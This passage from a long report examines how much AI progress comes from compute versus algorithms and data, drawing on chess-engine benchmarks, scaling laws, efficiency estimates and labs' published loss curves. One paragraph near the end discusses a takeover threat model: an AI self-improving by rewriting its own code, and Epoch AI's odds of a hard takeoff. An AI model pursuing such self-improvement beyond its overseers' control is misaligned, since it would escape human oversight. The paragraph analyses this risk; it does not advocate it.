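Hippke also tried to divide more recent progress between compute and algorithms. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one. Over the same period, good desktop processors became about eight times as fast at running the program. Hippke concludes that compute explains 30–50% of the gain in Elo and algorithms the rest. On a logarithmic scale, the eightfold hardware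 gain is three doublings and the 32-fold software gain is five, so compute's share is three-eighths. The games were very fast, and the study covers only one family of programs.

Informal evidence from a chess-programming forum supports the same conclusion. *The future of computer chess* (syzygy, 2025) discusses a match between Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, and a 2020 version of Stockfish on the same hardware. Fruit had a thousand times as much time and still lost heavily.

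At 242 Elo points per factor of ten, a thousandfold compute advantage should have given Fruit 726 points. It probably gave much less, because any one program gains less and less from extra compute. In Hippke's measurements, halving Stockfish 8's compute lowered its rating by only 14 points at the highest speed but by 335 at the lowest. The historical line rises 73 points per doubling at every speed, but it connects many different programs, and a single program need not follow it.

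### Scaling laws as controlled experiments

Language models offer better evidence, because researchers can hold the method fixed and change only the scale. They train many models, measure the loss of each and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results.

The best-known early study was by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They also varied the shape of the networks, for example by making them deep and narrow or shallow and wide. Shape made little difference, while parameters, data and compute made a great deal. When they divided compute between parameters and data as well as they knew how, the loss followed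 a power law,

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050,

where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050 ≈ 0.89, a reduction of 11%. The relation held while compute grew by a factor of about 100 million.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that this formula would eventually fail. It lets the loss fall towards zero, but nobody can predict text perfectly, because writers can choose what comes next. They estimated that the formula would break down by about 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Very large training runs now use around a hundred times that amount.

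Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their methods was to fix a compute budget and train models of many sizes within it. Small models had too few parameters to make good use of the budget, and large ones used it up before they had seen enough text. In between was the best size for that budget. The team also fitted a formula with a floor:

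L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that remains because text is unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to be trained on less text.

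Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. An earlier model, Gopher, had used about the same compute, with four times the parameters and about a quarter of the text. Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tasks.

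### What ten times the compute does to loss

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for their formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the colours of the points in a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the Hoffmann team confirmed, and that the paper had rounded its constants too heavily. The corrected version is

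L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

It recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, as Hoffmann's other methods did, so the correction made the main result more secure.

We can use it to see what happens to a model like Chinchilla when compute rises tenfold, with the increase split equally between parameters and data.

| Training compute | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
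| 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP (Chinchilla) | 1.974 | 0.157 | 7.2 |
| Ten times as much | 1.921 | 0.104 | 6.8 |
| A hundred times as much | 1.886 | 0.069 | 6.6 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that remains above the floor. The total loss falls by less than 3% with the first increase and by less than 2% with the second.

The same formula gives Gopher a predicted loss of 2.000. Chinchilla's better split between parameters and data therefore reduced predicted loss about as much as doubling Gopher's compute would have. A scaling law holds only for a given training method, and a better method lowers the loss at every level of compute.

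### How the scaling laws have held up

Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that loss falls smoothly as a power law but revise many of the details. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) examines how large the errors in the Hoffmann study's parameter counts could have been without changing its conclusions, and finds that the recommendation to scale parameters and data together still holds.

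*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) finds that a power law with a floor usually fits the data far better than an exponential curve does. Leaving out the floor, as the 2020 compute formula does, can more than halve the estimated exponent. The paper also finds that Hoffmann's single formula for parameters and data often fits much worse than other methods. Scaling laws appear even when a model learns to predict random walks on a random network, where the data contain no power laws. This suggests that smooth improvement comes from the learning process rather than from something peculiar to human language.

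Researchers still disagree about why the 2020 and 2022 studies recommended such different uses of compute for the same kind of model. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the training schedule, which the 2020 study had kept the same for long and short runs. Barkeshli and colleagues could reproduce the discrepancy by changing which parameters they counted.

Extrapolating scaling laws is also harder than the early papers suggested. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable. In its own experiments, the laws held even for models with a few million parameters when tuning was rigorous, though extrapolating from them still requires care. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local description of the data, since its slope can differ between experimental settings.

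Developers also no longer train under the conditions that these laws assume. The Hoffmann formula assumes that a model is trained on each token once, but *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes that developers often train models on the same text several times. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many developers also deliberately use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run. They accept a higher loss than they could have reached with the same training compute. The laws remain useful mainly because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, developers can use them to predict the loss of a model that needs a lot of compute from models that need much less.

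### Test scores of released models

Loss isn't the same as capability, so test scores are useful too. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Unlike the earlier study of five fields, its regression includes separate terms for release period and developer, so improvements shared by the whole field aren't attributed to compute. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

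Compute explained only 32% of the differences in performance among all 809 models, partly because the sample contains many variants of the same base models. The paper usually assigns a variant the training compute of its base model, so compute couldn't explain why one variant of a model beat another. The paper attributes 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute.

This larger figure depends on some doubtful data. The best model in the final period was GPT-4.5, and the paper uses an outside estimate of its training compute, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. On that estimate, GPT-4.5 scored somewhat below the regression's prediction, while Llama 2, the best model in the first period, scored well above its prediction. Growth in compute would then account for more than the whole improvement between them. If GPT-4.5 had used 10^26 FLOP instead, both models would have scored above their predictions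 by about the same margin, and compute would account for about two-thirds of the improvement. Compute remained the largest contributor when all such estimates were left out. The paper also excludes models trained to reason at length, and reports that including them makes progress at the frontier less dependent on compute.

### Exponential compute, steady gains

Historical and experimental evidence both show that, as long as the method stays the same, compute has to multiply to produce a roughly constant gain. In the 2020 study of language models, ten times the compute cut the loss by 11%. Thompson and colleagues' power-law fit for three-day weather forecasts gives a reduction in error of about 8% for the same increase. Each addition of compute achieved fairly little, and compute drove so much progress because it grew so much.

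The gain from each doubling of compute sometimes shrinks. Stockfish 8 gains less from each doubling as it gets faster, and a language model's loss falls by smaller steps as it approaches its minimum. Whether gains look constant also depends on the scale used to measure them. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in the ratio of points won to points lost, which roughly quadruples with every 242-point increase.

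The logarithmic relation supports Ngo's argument because it reduces the effect of any sudden increase in compute. NOAA's computing power rose in large jumps whenever a new supercomputer came into service, but even a tenfold jump would reduce the forecast error by only about a third of a degree. Computer chess improved by an average of 376 Elo points per decade. Based on the historical relation between compute and Elo, gaining that much at once from compute alone would take a 36-fold increase.

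The relation between compute and loss does not rule out a sudden gain from a better method, because a better method changes the curve itself. The loss curves also average over all kinds of text, and Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

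## How much progress comes from algorithms and data

A better training method lowers a model's loss at every level of compute, so developers can reach the same result with fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency measures that reduction. If a new model needs a tenth of the training compute that an equally good model needed three years earlier, efficiency has risen tenfold, whether the improvement came from the network's design, the training procedure or the data. Estimates of how fast efficiency rises range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year, and compute's share of AI progress depends on which is right.

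### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A training run of 10^25 FLOP using a method ten times as efficient as an earlier one has the same effective compute as a run of 10^26 FLOP using the earlier method. Effective compute is measured in operations performed with a reference method, which the analyst has to choose.

Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, and each factor's share of the growth is its share of that sum. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency sixfold. Effective compute then grows 4.5 × 6 = 27-fold a year, and compute's share is

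ln 4.5 / (ln 4.5 + ln 6) = 1.50 / (1.50 + 1.79) ≈ 46%.

Halving the estimate of efficiency growth, to a tripling each year, raises compute's share by only 12 percentage points, to 58%. Compute would supply nine-tenths of the growth only if efficiency improved by about 18% a year, and every central estimate is well above that.

The calculation assumes that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If a method's advantage depends on the amount of compute, there is no unique way to divide the credit between the two. For example, a new method might be no better than the old one at 1 unit of compute but 100 times as efficient at 10,000 units. If a field moves from the old method at 1 unit to the new method at 10,000, its effective compute, measured in operations of the old method, rises a millionfold.

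If we assume that compute grew first, it contributed four of those factors, and the change of method added two. If the method changed first, the change contributed nothing at the small scale, and compute gets credit for all six. Compute's share is therefore 67% or 100% depending on the assumed order, although the start and end are the same. In other cases the bias favors the new method. If the old method breaks down in large training runs, growing compute first achieves nothing, and the new method gets all the credit.

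### Estimates from 2020 to 2025

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, published an influential early estimate in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, whose success in a 2012 image-recognition contest set off the deep learning boom. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. The comparison is solid because it uses real training runs, but AlexNet's accuracy was easy to reach by 2019, and methods that help at that level may help more or less in the largest models.

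For *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction. They fitted a scaling law in which parameters and training text become more valuable each year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, so they estimated that efficiency grew almost threefold a year. They concluded that compute had contributed more than algorithms over the period. Their data came from text prediction, so the estimate can't include any gains from reinforcement learning.

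In December 2025, Ho and colleagues measured efficiency with the capability scores that underlie the ECI instead of loss. They assumed that

C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of its algorithms. To estimate k, they needed models that differed in compute and in little else. Meta's Llama models suited the purpose because each generation came in several sizes that shared a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 0.56 units.

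They used k to subtract compute's contribution from the scores of the most capable models. The remainder rose by 0.297 units a year. A developer would need e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 times as much compute every year to gain as much from compute alone, so they estimate that efficiency grows sixfold a year.

The best scores rose by about 0.55 units a year, of which 0.25 correspond to 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute, the figure in the worked example. By this estimate, compute supplied slightly less than half of recent progress. But the algorithmic share is a residual, so it includes everything other than training compute that raised scores. Gains from tuning models to benchmarks, or from letting them reason for longer before answering, would count as algorithmic efficiency.

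The estimate of k is also fragile, because the three Llama generations give quite different results. If k is low, compute adds little capability, so more of the gain is attributed to algorithms.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Efficiency growth per year | Compute's share, if training compute grows 4.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 48% |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 33% |

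Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure least, though they found no good reason to discard it. Their full range runs from no efficiency growth to 50-fold a year, which would put compute's share anywhere between 100% and 28%. They also tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not these were the most capable, and got a central estimate of ninefold. "About half" is a fair reading of the evidence, but it is uncertain.

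### Catching up with an earlier model

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the risks of advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate. For each of a series of capability levels, it tracks the smallest amount of training compute with which any model had reached that level. Between 2023 and 2025, this minimum fell 16-fold a year for the median level and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average.

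The results for single levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, often because the slope depended on a few models released within months of each other. Critics also objected that some starting points were wasteful. If the first developer to reach a level does so by using a lot of compute on an inefficient model, as many people believe xAI did with Grok 3, the next competent developer will seem to have made very large progress. This objection was only partly right, because removing Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold.

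A more basic problem is that catching up is easier than leading. Followers know that the result is possible, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason. The catch-up rate matters for how quickly a leader's abilities spread, but Ngo's argument is about how quickly the leader advances, so the sixfold estimate is more relevant.

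### Improvements that grow with scale

The sixfold figure still rests on the assumption that algorithms save compute by the same factor at every scale, which Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the alternative with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts network, which uses only some of its parts for each piece of text, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a training run of 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. Improvements whose benefit grows with training compute are called scale-dependent.

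Scaling laws show how a new method's efficiency advantage can grow with compute even if the method doesn't change. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as C^−a with an old method and as C^−b with a new one, where b is larger than a and C is compute measured in multiples of the scale at which the two perform equally. The old method needs C^(b/a) to match the new one at compute C, so the new method's efficiency advantage is C^(b/a − 1). If b is 1.2 times a, the advantage is tenfold when C is 100,000 and a hundredfold when C is ten billion.

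Earlier work implied that language-model training had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace this gain to specific innovations. When they removed individual innovations from a small modern model, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature contributed less than another factor of ten, so the total was under a hundredfold and most of the supposed gain remained unexplained.

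They then trained models at a series of scales. Most innovations helped by about the same factor at every scale, but the Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew than that of the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time. When they extrapolated to the scale of the largest models, the known innovations accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the change from LSTMs to Transformers. Dividing compute better between parameters and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, also became more valuable with scale.

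The 6,930-fold figure rests on extending curves from small experiments far beyond their range, so its precision is spurious. The gap between small and large scales is much better established, and it changes what the efficiency estimates mean. The 2024 study estimated that the Transformer reduced compute needs roughly sevenfold, because its statistical model assumed that each innovation had the same effect at all scales. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a good part of what looks like continuing algorithmic progress is the growing benefit of an old invention as compute increases. Most of that gain would not have appeared if training runs had stayed at their 2017 size.

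This makes compute more important than a 46% share suggests. How much more depends on the period over which progress is measured. A researcher who compares today's methods with those of 2012 at today's scale will count a decade of scale-dependent gains as algorithmic. Davidson guesses that AI companies instead measure their progress every few months, in which case growing compute would inflate the result only slightly.

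### Better data

Algorithmic efficiency, as usually defined, includes improvements in data, and some of the largest gains may have come from these. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of data from that of everything else. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, such as an old recipe with new text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

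With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over six years, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, data supplied about two-thirds of the combined gain. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public datasets drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and some used a trained classifier to select text likely to improve a model.

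The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other. Adding a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the order of the changes matters little here, unlike in the earlier example of compute and methods. If the gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is far below sixfold, which is expected if the most valuable innovations only help at large scale. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning.

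Patel and Han are cautious about extending their result to the largest models, which use up to ten million times as much compute. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a great deal. A large model has room to learn from both good and mediocre text, and strict filtering might leave so little that the developer would have to repeat it dozens of times. Much research on model design has also aimed to keep large runs from failing, for instance by preventing numerical instability or reducing the memory they need. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP shows almost none of the benefit of that work because the failures don't occur at that scale.

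Data also carries a different risk from model design, because filtering can improve a fixed supply of internet data only so much. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can extend that supply. They see no particular reason to expect it to fail, but if it falls short, the main source of the gains they measured would run out. This would threaten the pace of progress more than its smoothness.

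### What the laboratories disclosed

Outsiders usually have to guess how much compute the leading developers use. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released some of their own figures, which suggest that algorithms contribute more to progress than most outside estimates had indicated.

Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any single run. But he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

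He gives no percentage for "dominated", but the compute figure is informative. According to a note Willison (2025) posted on his blog, Anthropic said in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that later models would be much bigger. More than a year later, most of Anthropic's new models were still below 10^26 FLOP.

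Anthropic also says that outsiders have tended to overestimate its training compute. If such errors inflate the estimates for recent models more than those for old ones, statistical studies will overstate how fast compute grew and attribute too much progress to it. This may be one reason why Mertens and colleagues attributed 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute, though their main analysis also excluded reasoning models. However, IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other developers may depend more on scale.

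*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. The levels of the two curves can't be compared because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Within one company, the losses show how much of a model's improvement came from pretraining. Like GPT-4o and o1, several Claude models have the same loss but quite different scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

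| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

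The three Sonnet models gained more than ten capability points in eight months at the same loss. In 2026 the relation between loss and capability was erratic. Loss fell by 0.002 from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and by 0.011 from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, yet capability rose by nearly five points each time.

OpenAI's loss curve was almost flat for longer. The AI blogger thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 had much the same loss as GPT-4 almost three years earlier, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came after pretraining. A scaling law ties lower loss to more effective compute, so a flat curve means effective compute in pretraining hardly grew. The early part of the comparison is a little doubtful because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. If the published figures don't correct for this, they could hide some improvement. GPT-4o and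 the reasoning models that followed are safer to compare.

### Reinforcement learning also uses compute

Algorithms and compute both contributed to the capability gained at constant pretraining loss, because reinforcement learning takes a great deal of computation. A model usually has to attempt each task many times, and Anthropic runs thousands of different environments in which its models practise. Pretraining loss reflects neither this compute nor the new methods.

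This fits poorly with the concept of effective compute, which treats all training operations as interchangeable. Suppose a developer moves a tenth of its training compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning and the model becomes much more capable. Total training compute has not changed, so Ho and colleagues' method would count the improvement as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. That is reasonable for the first such shift, because someone had to invent it. If the developer then uses ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the further gain comes mostly from compute. But total training compute rises by only 90%, so the method would again attribute most of the gain to algorithms.

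Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question. Training compute doesn't include this, so the capability it adds is also counted in the residual. Training compute in the narrow sense has therefore mattered less in recent years than the scaling laws led people to expect, but compute of all kinds has probably mattered more than a split between "training compute" and "everything else" shows. The disclosures don't include spending on reinforcement learning or on answering questions, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the progress came from compute of all kinds.

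### What lumpy inventions mean for continuity

Ngo's argument assumes that inputs other than compute don't improve in sudden jumps. That assumption looks weak if a single invention, the Transformer, supplied most of a decade's algorithmic progress, especially since it appeared in one paper in 2017.

The Transformer's benefits came much more slowly than its discovery, because its advantage over the LSTM was modest in small training runs and grew as developers scaled up. When an invention's advantage depends on scale in this way, smooth growth in compute produces smooth growth in efficiency, even if the discovery itself was sudden. This works only if the discovery comes while training runs are still small. Developers can now use 10^25 FLOP or more to train a single model, so a comparable invention could deliver most of its benefit in the first full-size run. Developers might also overlook it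 for years, because it would look unimpressive in the small experiments researchers usually use to test ideas.

Even so, when effective compute grows 27-fold a year, an invention would have to multiply it by 27^10, or about 2 × 10^14, to count as a ten-year discontinuity. A method that made training a thousand times as efficient overnight would equal only 2.1 years of growth. The Transformer must have contributed at least an 83-fold gain to the 6,930-fold total, since a smaller factor would be less than half of the total on a logarithmic scale. At the slower pace of the worked example, in which efficiency triples each year, an 83-fold gain would have equaled 1.7 years of growth even if it had arrived all at once.

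These figures support Ngo's conclusion, but the standard is lenient. AI has advanced so fast that models released two years apart differ greatly in ability, so a laboratory that gained two years of progress overnight would be far ahead of its competitors. The calculation also assumes that the usual relationship between effective compute and capability continues to hold.

The arrival of reasoning models is the best recent test of how a major invention affects the trend. The best ECI scores began to rise nearly twice as fast in 2024, but they did not jump by several years' worth of progress at once. The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist breaks this down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, and each company's progress was roughly linear before and after the change.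 On this reading, Anthropic sped up later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later.

That explanation competes with METR's, which attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI's help with research. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, so the first explanation fits the late date only if Anthropic expanded this kind of training some time after introducing it. The company may instead have accelerated because it had more compute for experiments, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Whichever explanation is right, the trend changed slope without a large jump in level. If reinforcement learning was the cause, that pattern makes sense, because developers had something new to scale up and did so over several models.

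OpenAI's pretraining progress accelerated more sharply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. By November it had fallen about as far as it would have in five years at the old rate. That drop was spread over several models. The step from GPT-6.2 Astra to OpenAI's unreleased November model, from 0.761 to 0.732, was equivalent to about 1.3 years at the old rate.

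The old rate was unusually slow because OpenAI had been improving its models mainly by other means, so these "years" exaggerate the change. 机器之心 also reports METR's finding that OpenAI's capability scores did not speed up nearly as much. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend may be partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test dataset is small. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company credits the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

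Pachocki expects more, noting that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. He thinks AI researchers could produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. This is the most direct challenge to the premise that inputs other than compute won't jump, because a backlog of undiscovered ideas could yield gains much faster than hardware grows. Suppose that in one year such ideas raised efficiency a thousandfold instead of sixfold, while training compute grew 4.5-fold as before. Effective compute would rise 4,500-fold, equal to a little over two and a half years of progress at the earlier rate. A second such year would add as much again, and training compute would account for less than a fifth of the growth.

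## Whether algorithmic progress itself depends on compute

Researchers would still have to find the undiscovered ideas that Pachocki is counting on. In deep learning, they can seldom tell by reasoning alone whether a new method will work, so they train models with it and compare the results. The computing power a laboratory uses for these trials is called experiment compute. If a shortage of it limits how fast researchers find better algorithms, compute also drives part of algorithmic progress. Ngo's first premise would then be stronger than it appears from compute's direct share of about half.

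### Barnett's case for compute

Matthew Barnett defends this view in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. He argues that the availability of useful compute is the most important factor in AI progress, and that neither data nor algorithms is nearly as important.

Barnett relies on the rule from Hoffmann and colleagues that parameters and training text should grow by the same factor, so a developer with a hundred times the compute needs only ten times the text. He infers that compute will usually run short first. That doesn't quite follow, because text is finite, and finding ten times as much of it can be harder than manufacturing the chips for a hundred times the compute. He is also optimistic about the supply of data because one estimate has low-quality internet text keeping up with the growth of datasets until at least 2030, and because developers may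 be able to use compute to produce synthetic data.

His argument about algorithms begins with a coincidence. In several fields, including chess engines and programs that solve hard optimisation problems, better algorithms have contributed about as much to progress as better hardware. Barnett considers three places that algorithmic progress might come from:

1. Theoretical insights that programmers can adopt at once.
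2. Insights that only become useful when there is enough hardware to run them at scale.
3. Experiments, which take a lot of compute if researchers are to test all the reasonable options.

Pure insight doesn't explain why algorithms would improve at about the same rate as hardware. Scale-dependent improvement, as with the Transformer, and the need for compute to run experiments both could, because in each case how fast algorithms improve depends on how fast hardware does.

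The coincidence is suggestive but has other possible explanations. A field that attracts money gets more programmers as well as faster machines, so its algorithms and hardware could improve together without either causing the other. Barnett calls the conclusion speculative and recommends adopting it "only tentatively".

He argues that if compute is scarcer than talent, an AI that starts with little power can't easily become much more intelligent in a short time by rewriting its own code, because it would first need control of the semiconductor industry. He reports that Epoch AI's researchers give less than a 20% chance to a "hard takeoff", in which one system quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. But he expects AI to speed up research in general and trigger explosive economic growth this century.

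### How laboratories divide their compute

If experiments are as important as Barnett thinks, laboratories should spend heavily on them, and OpenAI apparently does. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Only a minority of that $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest probably paid for experiments, preliminary training runs and models that OpenAI never released.

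This is an outsider's estimate for one company in one year. Companies have begun to disclose more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down.

Heavy spending on experiments shows that laboratories find them worth the money, but it doesn't show how much progress would slow with less compute. A company with half the chips would presumably drop its least promising experiments first, and so lose less than half of its discoveries.

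### A model in which compute drives algorithms

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give the most explicit version of Barnett's idea in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They asked how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a roughly constant exponential rate.

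Their first equation makes the time horizon Y depend on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C),

where C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and F is some smooth function. Their second equation comes from the economics of innovation and describes how efficiency improves:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is experiment compute. The exponent λ measures how much faster discoveries come when researchers can run more experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β, so the rate rises with more experiments and falls as efficiency improves.

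If experiment compute grows steadily, these two effects come into balance. When efficiency is growing too slowly, E^λ outruns A^β and progress speeds up. When efficiency is growing too fast, A^β outruns E^λ and progress slows down. Growth settles where the two keep pace:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

"Growth" here means growth of the logarithm, so if something rises ninefold a year, halving its growth leaves it rising threefold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the adjustment takes only months, because compute is growing so quickly.

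The time horizon grows in proportion to the combined growth of C and A. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a laboratory's research compute, both grow as fast as the total, and so

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute,

where γ is the percentage increase in time horizon from a 1% increase in training compute. The two steady trends imply that γ is a constant. The time horizon therefore grows in proportion to compute, and if the growth of compute halves, so does the growth of the time horizon.

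Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency rises about 3.5-fold a year. Suppose training compute and experiment compute both grow 4.5-fold a year, so λ/β is ln 3.5 / ln 4.5 ≈ 0.83. If compute growth then halves on a log scale, to about 2.1-fold a year, efficiency growth falls to about 1.9-fold. Effective compute then grows fourfold a year instead of nearly sixteenfold, and the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. If efficiency instead kept growing 3.5-fold a year, effective compute would still grow more than sevenfold a year.

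To test part of the model, the team used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of several sizes trained in much the same way. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after fitting a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark. This rose to 95% after correcting for how well each model's training compute was divided between parameters and data.

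This is a good fit, though the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive. The evidence also bears only on the link between training compute and the time horizon. Comparing AI models that share a method can't show whether experiment compute is what produces better methods, which is the part of the theoretical model that would make compute the driver of everything.

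The second equation also treats discovery as a steady flow, so no single idea can be worth ten years of ordinary progress. That is reasonable for forecasting the average pace, but because the model assumes that algorithmic progress is smooth, it can't provide the evidence of smoothness that Ngo's argument needs.

### What a slowdown would cost

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which follow the earlier trend until about 2028 and then grow more slowly. If the time-horizon trend simply continued, AI would complete month-long tasks 50% of the time in 2029. Under the model, the slowdown in spending delays this to 2033. It delays an 80% success rate on such tasks by seven years.

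The delay is longer for higher reliability because the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. It needs to grow more to reach a month, so more of its growth happens after compute has slowed. The same reasoning applies to longer tasks.

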